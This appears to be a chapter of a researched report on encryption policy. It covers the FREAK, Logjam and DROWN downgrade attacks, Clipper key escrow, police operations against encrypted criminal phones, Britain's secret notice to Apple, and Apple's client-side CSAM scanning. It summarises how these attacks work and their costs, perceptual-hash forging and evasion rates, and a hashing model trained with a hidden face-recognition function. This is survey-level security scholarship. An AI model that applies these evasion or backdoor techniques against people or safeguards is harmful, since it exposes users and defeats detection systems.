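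Each day, Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) at the University of Michigan tested every HTTPS server at a public internet address. When the attack was announced on 3 March, 26.3% of these servers accepted export-grade RSA. Among servers with certificates that browsers trust, the share was 36.7%.

The vulnerable servers included those for the White House, the tax authority, the FBI's page for reporting tips and the NSA, the agency the export limits were meant to help. To demonstrate the attack, the researchers made a vulnerable browser display an altered version of the NSA's home page. They did not break into the agency's own computers, because its public site ran on the servers of Akamai, a company that delivers web pages for many customers. But an attacker on the network could have read a tip that an informant sent through the FBI's page from a vulnerable browser.

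Akamai and similar companies accounted for most of the exposed sites with trusted certificates, and they began removing the old suites at once. Within about a week, the share of servers with trusted certificates that were at risk fell from 36.7% to 6.5%. The speed of the change suggests that few customers still depended on the suites. Among the million most popular domains, which include many sites that run their own servers, the share fell only from 9.6% to 8.5%. The Senate and Securities and Exchange Commission sites were still listed as vulnerable on 10 March.

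### Logjam

Logjam attacked a different way of agreeing on a key, Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Two parties publicly choose a prime number and a base, say 23 and 5. Each picks a secret exponent, raises the base to that power, divides by the prime and sends the remainder. If the secrets are 3 and 9, the parties send 10 and 11. Each then raises the number it received to its own secret power and again takes the remainder. Both get 20, which becomes their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 10 and 11, and has to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 10, which is called finding a discrete logarithm.

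With a prime as small as 23, the eavesdropper could list the remainders for all 22 useful powers of 5 and then look up any secret used with those numbers. A full table for a 512-bit prime would be too large to build. The best known method, the number field sieve, instead builds a database of selected logarithms and uses it to calculate any individual logarithm. Building the database takes most of the computation and depends only on the prime, so one database helps to break every connection that uses that prime.

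Many servers used the same primes because suitable ones take effort to generate, so programmers built fixed primes into their software. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019), a shorter version of a 2015 paper, reports that 82% of the popular sites offering export-grade Diffie-Hellman used a single prime from the Apache web server. Another 10% used a second prime. The researchers spent a week on precomputation for each prime, partly using idle time on 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores. After that, breaking an individual connection took a median of 70 seconds on one server. Factoring a 512-bit RSA key on the same server would have taken about four days, and the attacker would have had to start again for the next key.

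A flaw in TLS itself let an attacker force the fallback. A server signed the prime it sent, but the signature did not cover the choice of cipher suite, so an attacker could pass an export-grade prime to a browser as part of an ordinary exchange with the signature still valid. Seventy seconds is longer than some browsers wait, but the team found ways to keep connections open, and some servers reused their secret values, which let an attacker break them in advance.

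In March 2015 the researchers scanned the whole public IPv4 address space and the million most popular domains. Of the 539,000 popular domains that used HTTPS, 8.4% were vulnerable. Browser makers responded by refusing short primes.

### DROWN

DROWN exploited SSLv2, the oldest surviving protocol, which dates from 1995 and had known flaws almost from the start. Most modern browsers could no longer use it, but servers often used the same RSA key for SSLv2 and current versions of TLS, which put modern connections at risk.

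The attacker first recorded about 1,000 ordinary connections, each containing a secret encrypted with the server's RSA key. The attacker then sent altered copies of those encrypted secrets to a server that still accepted SSLv2. The server's replies used 40-bit export encryption. By breaking it, the attacker could tell whether an altered secret had the right format, which revealed a little about the original. After about 40,000 SSLv2 connections, the attacker could decrypt one of the recorded sessions, which could expose a password.

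The full attack required about as much work as trying every 40-bit key a thousand times. Aviram and colleagues finished it in under eight hours for $440 on rented computers. One of their $400 graphics cards tested 515 million keys a second, enough to try every 40-bit key in 36 minutes. The machines Goldberg used in 1997 would have needed about 11 hours to do the same.

In January and February 2016 the team scanned the internet on eight ports used for web and email traffic. A third of all HTTPS servers were vulnerable, as were 22% of HTTPS servers with trusted certificates. Only 17% of HTTPS servers accepted SSLv2 themselves. The other vulnerable servers shared a key with a different service that did, often a mail server.

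### How much of this was the controls' fault

The scans counted vulnerable servers but could not show whether anyone had attacked them, so the actual damage from export-grade encryption is unknown. The share of the exposure that came from the export rules is easier to estimate.

Logjam provides the best evidence. Adrian and colleagues calculated how many popular sites would be exposed to an attacker who could break any 512-bit prime. The total was 118 if the attacker only listened, and 45,100 if the attacker could also force connections into weaker modes. Nearly all the exposure came from modes that existed because of the export rules, since hardly any popular site still chose such short primes for ordinary connections in 2015.

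The same study shows that engineers also created a serious weakness that no export rule had required, by having many servers share a few 1,024-bit primes. The team estimated that special hardware costing roughly $13 million could complete the precomputation for one of these primes in a year, though such estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten. An attacker who broke the most common prime could read connections to 17.9% of popular HTTPS sites just by listening. Probably only a government could afford this, whereas a university team could break the export-grade primes with spare computer time.

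Software companies and server operators also had fifteen years to remove the old modes. CERT/CC's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws, attributes FREAK to inadequate encryption strength and a negotiation that could settle on a less secure algorithm. The export rules caused the first fault, but a programming mistake let attackers exploit it in modern browsers.

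The case against the controls is weakest for DROWN, because SSLv2 had flaws of its own, operators had chosen to reuse their keys, and bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, made things worse. OpenSSL's developers had meant to disable SSLv2 by default in 2010, but one bug let attackers select SSLv2 ciphers anyway, even on servers whose operators had turned export encryption off. Other bugs left 26% of HTTPS servers open to a faster attack, which took under a minute and did not require breaking export encryption. But the most serious of those bugs was in the handling of a message field that SSLv2 had only to support export-grade keys.

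The export rules are therefore mostly to blame for the existence of the weak modes, and the industry for their survival after 2000. FREAK and Logjam could not have worked as they did without the rules, while some form of DROWN might have. But officials could have expected removal to be slow. The government could end its restriction by publishing a new regulation, whereas removing the weak encryption required changes by library authors, browser makers and the operators of millions of servers, few of whom had any reason to hurry. Meanwhile, the attacks became easier to carry out. Adrian and colleagues note that the designers of the export limits intended that only the NSA would be able to break such keys.

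Green concludes that encryption back doors "are never worth it". The three attacks support that conclusion only for weaknesses that anyone with enough computing power can exploit. A system that gives the authorities their own secret key has different risks.

TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, has no export-grade suites. It also drops the RSA key exchange that FREAK and DROWN exploited, and allows Diffie-Hellman only with approved groups that are large enough to resist these attacks. After DROWN, OpenSSL's developers made it impossible to configure a vulnerable server. But a server can support both TLS 1.3 and older versions, and researchers had shown before TLS 1.3 was final that sharing a certificate between versions could expose the newer one to attack. Equipment that no one updates can also keep running the original code, and Aviram and colleagues expected some servers to remain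 vulnerable for years.

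## Government access to encrypted data, from the Clipper chip to Apple in Britain

The export limits left products weak against anyone with enough computing power. To avoid that problem, supporters of exceptional access would keep encryption strong against outsiders but build in a way for the authorities to read the data. One method is key escrow, in which a third party stores a copy of each key. The US government first promoted this approach widely in 1993, with a chip for encrypting telephone calls.

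### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Matt Blaze, who worked at the company's Bell Laboratories, recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) that officials worried criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The NSA therefore hurriedly designed a different system that the police could get into. The government persuaded AT&T to adopt it, partly by agreeing to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each, and AT&T recalled the DES models.

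According to the National Academies study, Clinton administration officials later said they had seen two alternatives to key escrow. Doing nothing might have made wiretaps useless, and promoting weak encryption would have left businesses and individuals exposed. They hoped that strong products with escrowed keys would reduce demand for products whose data the police could not read.

*Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) gives the fullest description of the system. Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. The Clipper chip scrambled calls with Skipjack, an NSA cipher. Skipjack's 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than the DES key, so there were about 17 million times as many keys to try.

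At the factory, each chip received a serial number, a unique secret device key and a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. A computer split the device key into two parts. NIST kept one part and a Treasury office kept the other. Either part alone was useless, so a corrupt official at one agency could not reconstruct the key.

For each encrypted call, the two devices agreed on a new key, called the session key. Each chip also sent a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number, a 16-bit checksum to detect tampering, and the session key encrypted with the chip's device key. The chip encrypted the whole block with the family key. A receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had a valid block.

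Police who intercepted such a call on a lawful wiretap could decrypt the block with the family key and read the serial number. They then sent the number to both agencies with certification of their legal authority. The agencies supplied their parts of the device key, and a special machine combined them, recovered the session key and decrypted the call. The designers' eventual goal was for this to take no more than two hours.

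The NSA kept Skipjack secret so that nobody could build a version without the access field. Denning and other outside experts examined it and found no significant risk of a hidden flaw, but everyone else had to trust their review.

### Why the scheme failed

The NSA lent Blaze a card that used a more advanced version of the chip to encrypt email and other data. In 1994 he found that the chip receiving a message could not check whether the access field contained a session key that the police could recover. It checked only the checksum, which had just 65,536 possible values. A user could therefore find a false field that passed the check, which Denning and Smid estimated would take about 42 minutes. The police would then be unable to decrypt the user's messages, which would still have the full protection of Skipjack.

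Denning and Smid replied that 42 minutes was far too long for a telephone call, and that AT&T's telephone device gave users no way to run the search. Later cards would pause or lock after too many failed attempts. NIST also defended the design in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994), describing key escrow as voluntary and as the only available technology that combined very secure communications with lawful wiretaps.

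These answers dealt with most of the practical danger from Blaze's discovery, but Denning and Smid conceded a larger weakness. Someone determined to avoid government access could use a different encryption product, as long as the person at the other end had it too. Members of a drug gang could easily arrange that. The scheme might still have caught careless criminals if Clipper had become standard in ordinary telephones.

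The Clipper chip never came into wide use. By early 1996 AT&T had sold between 10,000 and 15,000 telephone security devices in four models, not all of which contained the chip. The National Academies study reports that the model with only Clipper was bought mainly by government customers. Most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to Blaze's note, *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*.

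Blaze does not think his own discovery caused the chip to fail. It was becoming possible to encrypt data in software at almost no cost, while Clipper required buyers to pay for special hardware and to trust a secret cipher and a government database of keys. Permission to export Clipper products to most customers was an advantage, but it did not overcome these objections. Officials tried several more schemes, called "key recovery", before they relaxed the export rules.

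### The case against exceptional access

Clipper's failure left open whether a better design could work. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze and Diffie, addressed that question in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). They argued that any system meeting the government's requirements would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than one without a recovery feature. The police wanted access at any hour, quickly and without the user's knowledge. Providing it across a whole economy would have required handling millions of keys and requests from thousands of police forces, and criminals could have bribed or deceived staff at any escrow agency.

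In 2015, after American and British leaders had renewed their demands for access, many of the same experts published *Keys Under Doormats*. The paper raised three technical objections. First, modern messaging systems delete each key soon after use so that a thief who steals a phone or server cannot read old messages. Exceptional access would require someone to keep those keys or an equivalent. Second, it would make software more complicated, which would lead to more flaws. Third, whoever held the access keys would become a target for hostile intelligence services. The experts also asked which governments would get access, since a company that gave it to Britain would find it hard to refuse China.

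In 1996, the National Academies panel had already rejected a ban on encryption without escrow, because people could get round such a ban in many ways and it would raise constitutional problems. But the panel accepted that encryption would significantly impair some criminal investigations and prosecutions. It recommended that the government explore escrow for its own uses to better understand how it might work (*NRC Cryptography Report*, 1996).

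Police and ministers reply that every other private space can be searched with a warrant. In November 2026 a British government spokesperson pointed out that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or parcels, and argued that the online world should be no different. This is a reasonable aim for the law, but it does not answer the engineers' objection that searching one house leaves the neighbours' locks intact, whereas changing a messaging service affects all its users.

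Some proposals try to meet that objection with a narrower design. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior technical officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested in 2018 that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation. Nobody would need to store keys or weaken the cipher. But the company would have to change its software to hide a participant from the others in the conversation, and a hacker or a government could abuse that ability against anyone.

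Also in 2018, the software designer Ray Ozzie described a system in which a locked phone would store its passcode in encrypted form, and only the manufacturer could decrypt it for the police. Investigators would need the phone itself, and unlocking it would permanently disable it, which rules out secret or mass surveillance. Ozzie argued that manufacturers already guard equally valuable keys for approving software updates. Critics answered that staff would have to use the unlocking keys for a constant stream of police requests, giving thieves many more opportunities to steal them. Ozzie's design carries less risk than Clipper because a stolen key would be useless without the phone, but the design would not help the police read messages in transit.

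(Scanning files on the user's own device is a further form of access, which requires no stored keys.)

### Greece and Salt Typhoon

Many governments require telephone networks to include a wiretapping function, so these networks offer some evidence of how built-in access can be misused. In 2004 intruders planted software in the exchanges of Vodafone Greece that secretly turned this function on. For months it copied the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, to prepaid mobile phones. Ericsson, which made the exchanges, had supplied the wiretapping function in a software update. Vodafone had not bought the program for managing the function, so it had no ordinary record of the taps. Technicians found the rogue software in March 2005 while investigating undelivered text messages.

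Twenty years later, American officials discovered that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had entered the networks of several large telephone and internet companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced in November 2024 that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. A foreign intelligence service could learn from that information which of its agents the FBI was watching. In December CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

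Neither case involved escrowed encryption keys, and Salt Typhoon would have been a serious breach even if the companies had had no wiretapping systems, because the hackers also took ordinary network data. The Greek case is the closer parallel to key escrow, because the exchange already contained a wiretapping system and the intruders did not have to write a complete one. A store of encryption keys would probably attract at least as much effort.

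### How often encryption defeats a wiretap

Since 2002, the American courts' annual report on wiretaps has included how often encryption prevented the police from getting the evidence they wanted. Blaze notes that in 2010 the police encountered encryption in 6 of 3,194 cases and lost evidence in none. He concluded that the worst fears of the 1990s had not come true.

The figures rose as messaging services made end-to-end encryption the default. For 2019, the courts reported encryption in about 460 wiretaps, and police could not decipher the messages in about 440 of them. Judges authorised around 3,200 wiretaps that year, so encryption blocked at least part of roughly one wiretap in seven. Blaze's 2011 conclusion therefore understates the later problem.

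But the figures do not show how many investigations failed. Police may have read a suspect's text messages but not their WhatsApp chats, or solved the case through an informant. The count could also be too low, because detectives who know that a suspect uses an encrypted app may never apply for a wiretap. The count also leaves out locked phones. The FBI said it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 of those in fiscal 2017, then admitted in 2018 that it had counted many of them more than once.

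Blaze also explains why so few of the early wiretaps failed. Encryption protects a message in transit, but the sender and recipient need to read it, so a readable copy or the key usually exists on some computer. Police who have a particular suspect can target that computer. Because this method does not work for collecting everyone's messages in bulk, Blaze considers it a more accountable form of surveillance.

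### Phones made for criminals

Determined actors have often avoided mainstream products. In 2007 the Global Islamic Media Front, a propaganda group that supported al-Qaeda, released an encryption program called Mujahideen Secrets. A US key escrow law would not have affected it. Organised criminals preferred paid services, and several companies sold them modified phones with encrypted messaging.

EncroChat, one of the largest encrypted phone services, had about 60,000 users, who paid roughly €1,500 for six months' service. French police found its servers in Roubaix, in northern France. In spring 2020 they and Dutch police used access to the system to send the handsets software that copied messages the encryption would otherwise have protected. Europol, the EU's police agency, reported in 2023 that the operation had led to 6,558 arrests and the seizure or freezing of nearly €900 million. Belgian,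 French and Dutch police did something similar to a rival service, Sky ECC, and announced in March 2021 that they had monitored about 70,000 of its users.

The FBI went further and ran a service itself. After American authorities shut down an earlier supplier in 2018, a developer building a new encrypted phone, ANOM, agreed to work with the bureau. Its app secretly sent the authorities a copy of every message, with a key to read it. Criminals distributed about 12,000 of the phones to one another in more than 100 countries. When the police ended the operation in June 2021, they had about 27 million messages and had made more than 800 arrests.

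ANOM was a pure case of exceptional access, but few law-abiding people bought the phones, so a stolen access key would have harmed far fewer of them than a flaw in WhatsApp. For the same reason, the method cannot catch a murderer who uses the same app as everybody else. The police would have to hack that person's phone individually, which depends on software flaws. The authorities have a reason to keep those flaws secret from the manufacturer, and that leaves other users exposed to anyone else who finds them.

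Defendants have challenged the evidence in many courts. British law generally bars prosecutors from using messages that the police intercept during transmission, but in 2021 the Court of Appeal in London allowed the EncroChat evidence because the software had taken the messages from storage on the handsets. French authorities kept the details of the hacking tool secret on national defence grounds, and defendants' lawyers objected that they could not test its reliability. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2024 that prosecutors in one member state could request EncroChat data that another already held. It added that courts must exclude evidence likely to be decisive if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively. In Australia, where police had worked with the FBI on ANOM, parliament passed a law in 2024 to confirm that collecting the messages had not been unlawful interception.

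These operations worked well against the people who had gone to the most trouble to avoid surveillance, and they required no change to mainstream encryption. But arrest totals do not show how many users escaped or moved to another service, or what a general access law would have added.

### Britain's notices to Apple

Britain nevertheless tried to get access to a mainstream service. Apple normally encrypts the data customers store in iCloud but keeps the keys to most of it, so it can comply with lawful requests. Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting, keeps the keys to backups, photos, notes and some other data only on the user's devices. Apple still holds the keys for mail, contacts and calendars.

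Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that the notice obliges the company to maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, which can include removing encryption the company has applied. The notice does not itself authorise any surveillance. The company needs the home secretary's permission to reveal that it has received one.

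On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received such a notice, demanding access to protected data worldwide. Later that month Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, suggests that this withdrawal effectively complied with the notice. That seems doubtful if the Post was right that the demand was worldwide, since users elsewhere kept the setting. Apple also challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

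The American government objected. President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. In August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. Two senior British officials told the newspaper that Washington was no longer pressing Britain to withdraw it. According to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), people believed the new order applied only to Britain. American diplomacy therefore seems to have narrowed the demand without ending it.

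The government refused to confirm that any notice existed. At first it wanted even Apple's lawsuit kept secret, but the tribunal rejected this in April 2025. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals then brought their own case. The tribunal later dismissed Apple's original claim because of a "change of circumstances", and Apple filed another in July 2026. According to the judgment by Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), two members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal shortly before a hearing that September to say Britain had allowed Apple to brief the vice president and the attorney general but not Congress.

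On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The government had argued that confirmation would damage national security, but the judges decided it would tell hostile groups little they did not already know. They also inferred that officials had authorised the press briefings behind some of the newspaper reports. The government had produced no assessment showing that the April 2025 disclosures had done harm, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). Keenan and Basri write that no British court had previously confirmed such a notice against the government's wishes.

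The judges accepted that publishing the notice's full content would be damaging, so it remains secret. They have not ruled on whether the notice is lawful. Apple argues that the 2016 Act does not let ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and that the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose requires. The parties expect a full hearing, partly in private, in the first half of 2027.

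After the ruling, the government spokesperson said that Apple had helped the police catch criminals for several years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Investigators could fairly see it that way, because Advanced Data Protection removes access that the police used to have. But a criminal who wants to prevent that access can still store files elsewhere or encrypt them before uploading. The restriction is more likely to affect people who accept whatever settings Apple offers, including careless offenders and a much larger number of customers who have done nothing wrong. The government has not published how many investigations the setting had obstructed.

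As of 21 November 2026, new users in Britain could not turn on Advanced Data Protection. Apple has told users who already had it that they will eventually have to turn it off to keep using their iCloud accounts, but has not set a deadline.

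## Apple's plan to scan photos on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones in the United States would check photos for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) before uploading them to iCloud Photos, its online photo storage service. Other companies already compared users' pictures with lists of known abuse images on their own servers. Apple's approach, called client-side scanning, makes the comparison on the user's device, so it can work even if the company has no key to decrypt the uploaded photos. According to *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), police and intelligence agencies had lobbied for client-side scanning since 2018, and Apple was the first to propose a concrete design.

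Apple held the keys to its customers' iCloud photos at the time and could have searched them on its servers. It argued in *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) that checking on the phone was more private, because Apple would learn about a customer's photos only if the account held a collection of known abuse images. (Apple also announced a separate feature that warns children about sexually explicit pictures in Messages. That feature uses no list of known images and sends nothing to Apple or the police.)

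### From photo to safety voucher

The phone would first compute a perceptual hash of each photo with a program called NeuralHash. According to *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021), a neural network takes the picture, resized to 360 by 360 pixels, and produces 128 numbers that describe its visual features. The program treats these numbers as a point in space and checks which side of each of 96 fixed planes the point lies on. Each plane gives a 1 or a 0, so the hash is 96 bits long. Resizing a photo or turning it black and white should move the point only slightly, so that it crosses no plane and the hash stays the same. But a different picture can land on the same side of every plane as the original, which causes a false match, and an edited copy can cross a plane, which causes a miss.

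Apple could not make the list of hashes itself because it could not legally hold the images. It planned to get hashes from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for reports of such material, and from at least one similar organisation under a different government. Apple (2021) said in a security review that it would use only hashes that appeared on lists from two countries. Every iPhone in the world would carry the same list as part of its operating system, and users could compare the list's fingerprint with one that Apple published.

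The phone could not read the list. Eric Rescorla, an engineer at Mozilla, explained on the blog Educated Guesswork that Apple would "blind" each hash with a key that only Apple held and store the result in a table. The phone would then use private set intersection, which compares two lists without revealing the items that differ. *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) sets out the mathematics, which is related to the Diffie-Hellman key exchange.

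Apple picks a secret exponent *a* and puts the value L = gᵃ on every phone, where g is a public number. It turns each hash x on the list into a number h(x) and stores h(x)ᵃ in the table. For a photo with hash y, the phone looks up T, the entry at the position where y would be. It then picks two random numbers, b and c, and calculates:

- Q = h(y)ᵇ × gᶜ, which it sends to Apple;
- S = Tᵇ × Lᶜ, which it uses as a key to encrypt information about the photo.

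Apple raises Q to its secret power and gets h(y)ᵃᵇ × gᵃᶜ. If the photo is on the list, T equals h(y)ᵃ, so S is the same number and Apple has the key. Otherwise, Apple's number is useless. The phone does the same calculation in both cases, and nothing on it shows whether there was a match.

The phone would upload each photo with the encrypted information, which Apple called a safety voucher. The voucher would contain a low-resolution copy of the photo under a second layer of encryption. To remove that layer, Apple would need a key that the phone had divided among the vouchers by threshold secret sharing. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and 30 determine a curve of degree 29. The key can be the height at which that curve crosses the vertical axis. Each matching voucher gives Apple one point, and with only 29 points, every possible key is still equally likely.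 Decentralized Thoughts' *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system* (2021) describes this combination as a threshold version of private set intersection. Phones would also send dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count an account's matches before the account reached the threshold.

Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would decrypt the low-resolution copies and check them with a second, independent hash. An employee would then look at them. If they showed child abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC.

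### One account in a trillion

Apple promised that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion each year. With a billion accounts, that would be about one mistake every thousand years.

The company had run 100 million ordinary photos against NCMEC's list and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. It called this a margin of two orders of magnitude, although the difference is actually a factor of about 33. At the assumed rate, a person with a million photos should expect one false match. If the errors are independent, the chance of many more falls very quickly:

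| False matches among a million photos | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% |
| At least 5 | 1 in 270 |
| At least 10 | 1 in 9 million |
| At least 15 | 1 in 3 trillion |
| At least 30 | 1 in 7 × 10³² |

A threshold of 15 would therefore have been enough for a million photos. Apple chose 30 because it assumed that every customer's library was larger than the largest one it stored. With 30, the chance stays below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos.

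The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the errors being independent. If a library contains 30 related pictures that either all match or all fail to match, the chance of 30 false matches is one in a million, the same as for a single picture and a million times the promised rate. People often take many photos of the same child or beach. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, objected that nobody outside Apple knew what the 100 million test photos showed, and that a hash may not work equally well on all kinds of image. If it makes more mistakes with one kind of picture, those mistakes will be concentrated in the accounts of people who take that kind.

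The figure also holds only if nobody is trying to cause false matches. Someone who can make harmless pictures match the list could send 30 of them to an enemy. Apple relied on the second hash, not the threshold, to reject such pictures, and on the employee to catch any that got through. These checks make a false report to the police much less likely, but they do not restore the one-in-a-trillion figure, and the employee might still look at an innocent person's photos.

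### The attacks on NeuralHash

Apple had already included a version of NeuralHash in its operating systems. Less than two weeks after the announcement, a developer extracted it and published a way to run it on other computers. Within hours, other people produced two visibly different pictures with the same hash. Apple replied that this was a generic version, not the final one. Rescorla, writing in Educated Guesswork, was not alarmed. He had expected both forged matches and evasion, and thought Apple had some countermeasures, though imperfect ones. He was surprised only that the program was already on people's devices.

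Struppek and colleagues then measured how often such attacks worked. In place of the real list, they used the hashes of 20,580 dog photos. They altered 10,000 unrelated pictures and made about 90% match the hash of a dog photo, usually with changes that were hard to notice. They could also change the hash of every picture they tried, almost invisibly. Ordinary photo editing often changed the hash too.

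They also tested whether a hash reveals anything about its picture. A program given only the hash picked the correct category out of 85 for 8.8% of pictures, compared with 1.2% for random guessing. One hash leaks little, but someone with thousands of a person's hashes could form a rough idea of what that person photographs.

Other perceptual hashes had the same problem. Two months before Apple's announcement, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested earlier hashes in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* against an attacker who did not know how they worked. More than 99.9% of the altered images escaped detection while keeping their content. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They tested NeuralHash and two hashes that companies use on their servers, Microsoft's PhotoDNA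 and Facebook's PDQ, and found all three fairly robust under limits they considered realistic.

Part of this disagreement comes from how much each team assumes the attacker knows. A company that scans on its own server can keep its program secret and watch for people testing it. Client-side scanning puts the program on the phone, where anyone with enough skill can study it at leisure. The more pessimistic results are therefore the better guide to client-side scanning.

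But a determined offender did not need any of these attacks, because Apple's system checked only photos on their way to iCloud Photos, and a user could turn that service off. The system could catch only people who stored known abuse images there without considering that they might be scanned. There may be many such people. Facebook scanned openly and still made more than 20 million reports of suspected CSAM in a single year. The research on evasion shows that the system would have missed careful offenders, but that was already clear from Apple's own description. The forged matches were a more serious finding, because they could affect people who had done nothing wrong.

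### Tests since 2025

The largest later test of NeuralHash used unmanipulated photos. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a paper for a 2026 security conference, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces and found 12 pairs of different pictures with identical hashes. The first pair appeared after about 70,000 photos. If the hash's 96 bits were random and independent, the first would be expected after about 280 trillion. But for faces, 30 of the bits took one value noticeably more often than the other, and many bits were correlated. An equally large set of pictures without people produced no false matches. Apple reproduced the results.

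This supports Open Privacy's objection that the error rate depends on the subject of the photo. It does not show how many customers Apple would have wrongly flagged, because the researchers compared celebrities with one another, not with a list of abuse images. Twelve falsely matched pairs among 202,599 photos is one in every 1.7 billion possible pairs. At that rate, a portrait checked against 1,700 similar portraits would have about a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, which was Apple's worst-case figure. Real lists are far longer but contain very different pictures, and Apple's test against NCMEC's list found far fewer errors. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold CSAM to help with a direct test, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper.

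They also found that NeuralHash gave different hashes to 65% of the unblurred pictures they judged to be copies or near-copies. That figure probably overstates the failure rate, since they counted some separate photos of nearly the same pose as copies. Even so, it suggests that the system would have missed many of the images it was meant to detect.

Recent attacks have also fooled PhotoDNA. In *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) worked out a mathematical description of the program, which Microsoft had kept secret. They could then force or avoid matches in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or near 100%. CyberInsider reported that Microsoft had confirmed that at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use.

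Newer hashes do only a little better by themselves. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight hashes, including NeuralHash and several designs from 2024 to 2026. An attacker who knew how the hash worked succeeded 98.6% of the time on average. Two designs from 2025 that were trained specifically to resist attack still failed about 94% of the time, and one of them also matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, which makes it useless as a filter. An attacker without inside knowledge succeeded 20.6% of the time on average. In that test, NeuralHash failed 35% of the time and DINOHash, from 2025, about 16%.

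Sun and colleagues then added a defence that works with existing hashes. It cut the well-informed attacker's success rate to 11.8% on average, and from 100% to 20.6% for NeuralHash. The defence compares many slightly altered versions of the two pictures and takes a majority vote. It also makes invisible changes to a picture before its owner publishes it, so that later copies are easier to recognise. This second step suits a photographer protecting a copyright but cannot help with abuse images, because offenders publish those and the copies are already in circulation. With the voting alone, the attacker still succeeded 43.8% of the time.

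### Could the list grow?

*Bugs in our Pockets*, a paper by fourteen computer scientists, argued that client-side scanning is a form of bulk interception, an objection that better hashes would not have resolved. Several of the fourteen, including Diffie, Blaze and Schneier, had opposed key escrow in the 1990s. A wiretap targets a suspect after a judge has reviewed the case, whereas a scanner on every phone searches everyone, without a warrant or any reason for suspicion. Encrypting data in transit means little, according to the paper, if software has already searched it. Antivirus programs also search a device, but they do so on behalf of its owner.

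Abelson and colleagues' second argument was that the scanning could later be expanded. They wrote that "only policy decisions" would prevent a government from adding other material to the list, and that a software update could extend the search from pictures to text. The European Union was already discussing scanning for terrorism and organised crime as well as child abuse. Their most extreme example was Green Dam, a filter that China ordered for new computers in 2009. The government presented it as protection against pornography, but it also searched for and reported terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement. The filter had a flaw that let any website take over the computer.

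Apple's two-country rule and its human reviewers were meant to prevent this, and the company said it would refuse all demands to widen the search. Outside auditors could confirm that the list on the phone came from the two organisations and that Apple had added nothing, but not what the pictures showed. These safeguards would have made it hard for one government to add pictures secretly, but would have done less to stop two allied governments acting together, or one that openly passed a law. Britain's secret notice to Apple, described in the previous section, suggests that a promise to refuse may not last once a government can legally compel the company.

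The scanning program could also have a hidden second function. Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, trained a hashing model both to find copies of known images and to recognise one particular person's face. It identified new photos of that person 67% of the time and was still as good at its official task. It did not react to faces in general, which would make the extra function hard to discover. The supplier could turn the function on by adding one picture to the list, and that picture could look like ordinary illegal material, so an auditor would see nothing odd. This attack needs a dishonest supplier, and in Apple's design the supplier was Apple. The danger would be more realistic if a government supplied the software and received the flagged pictures.

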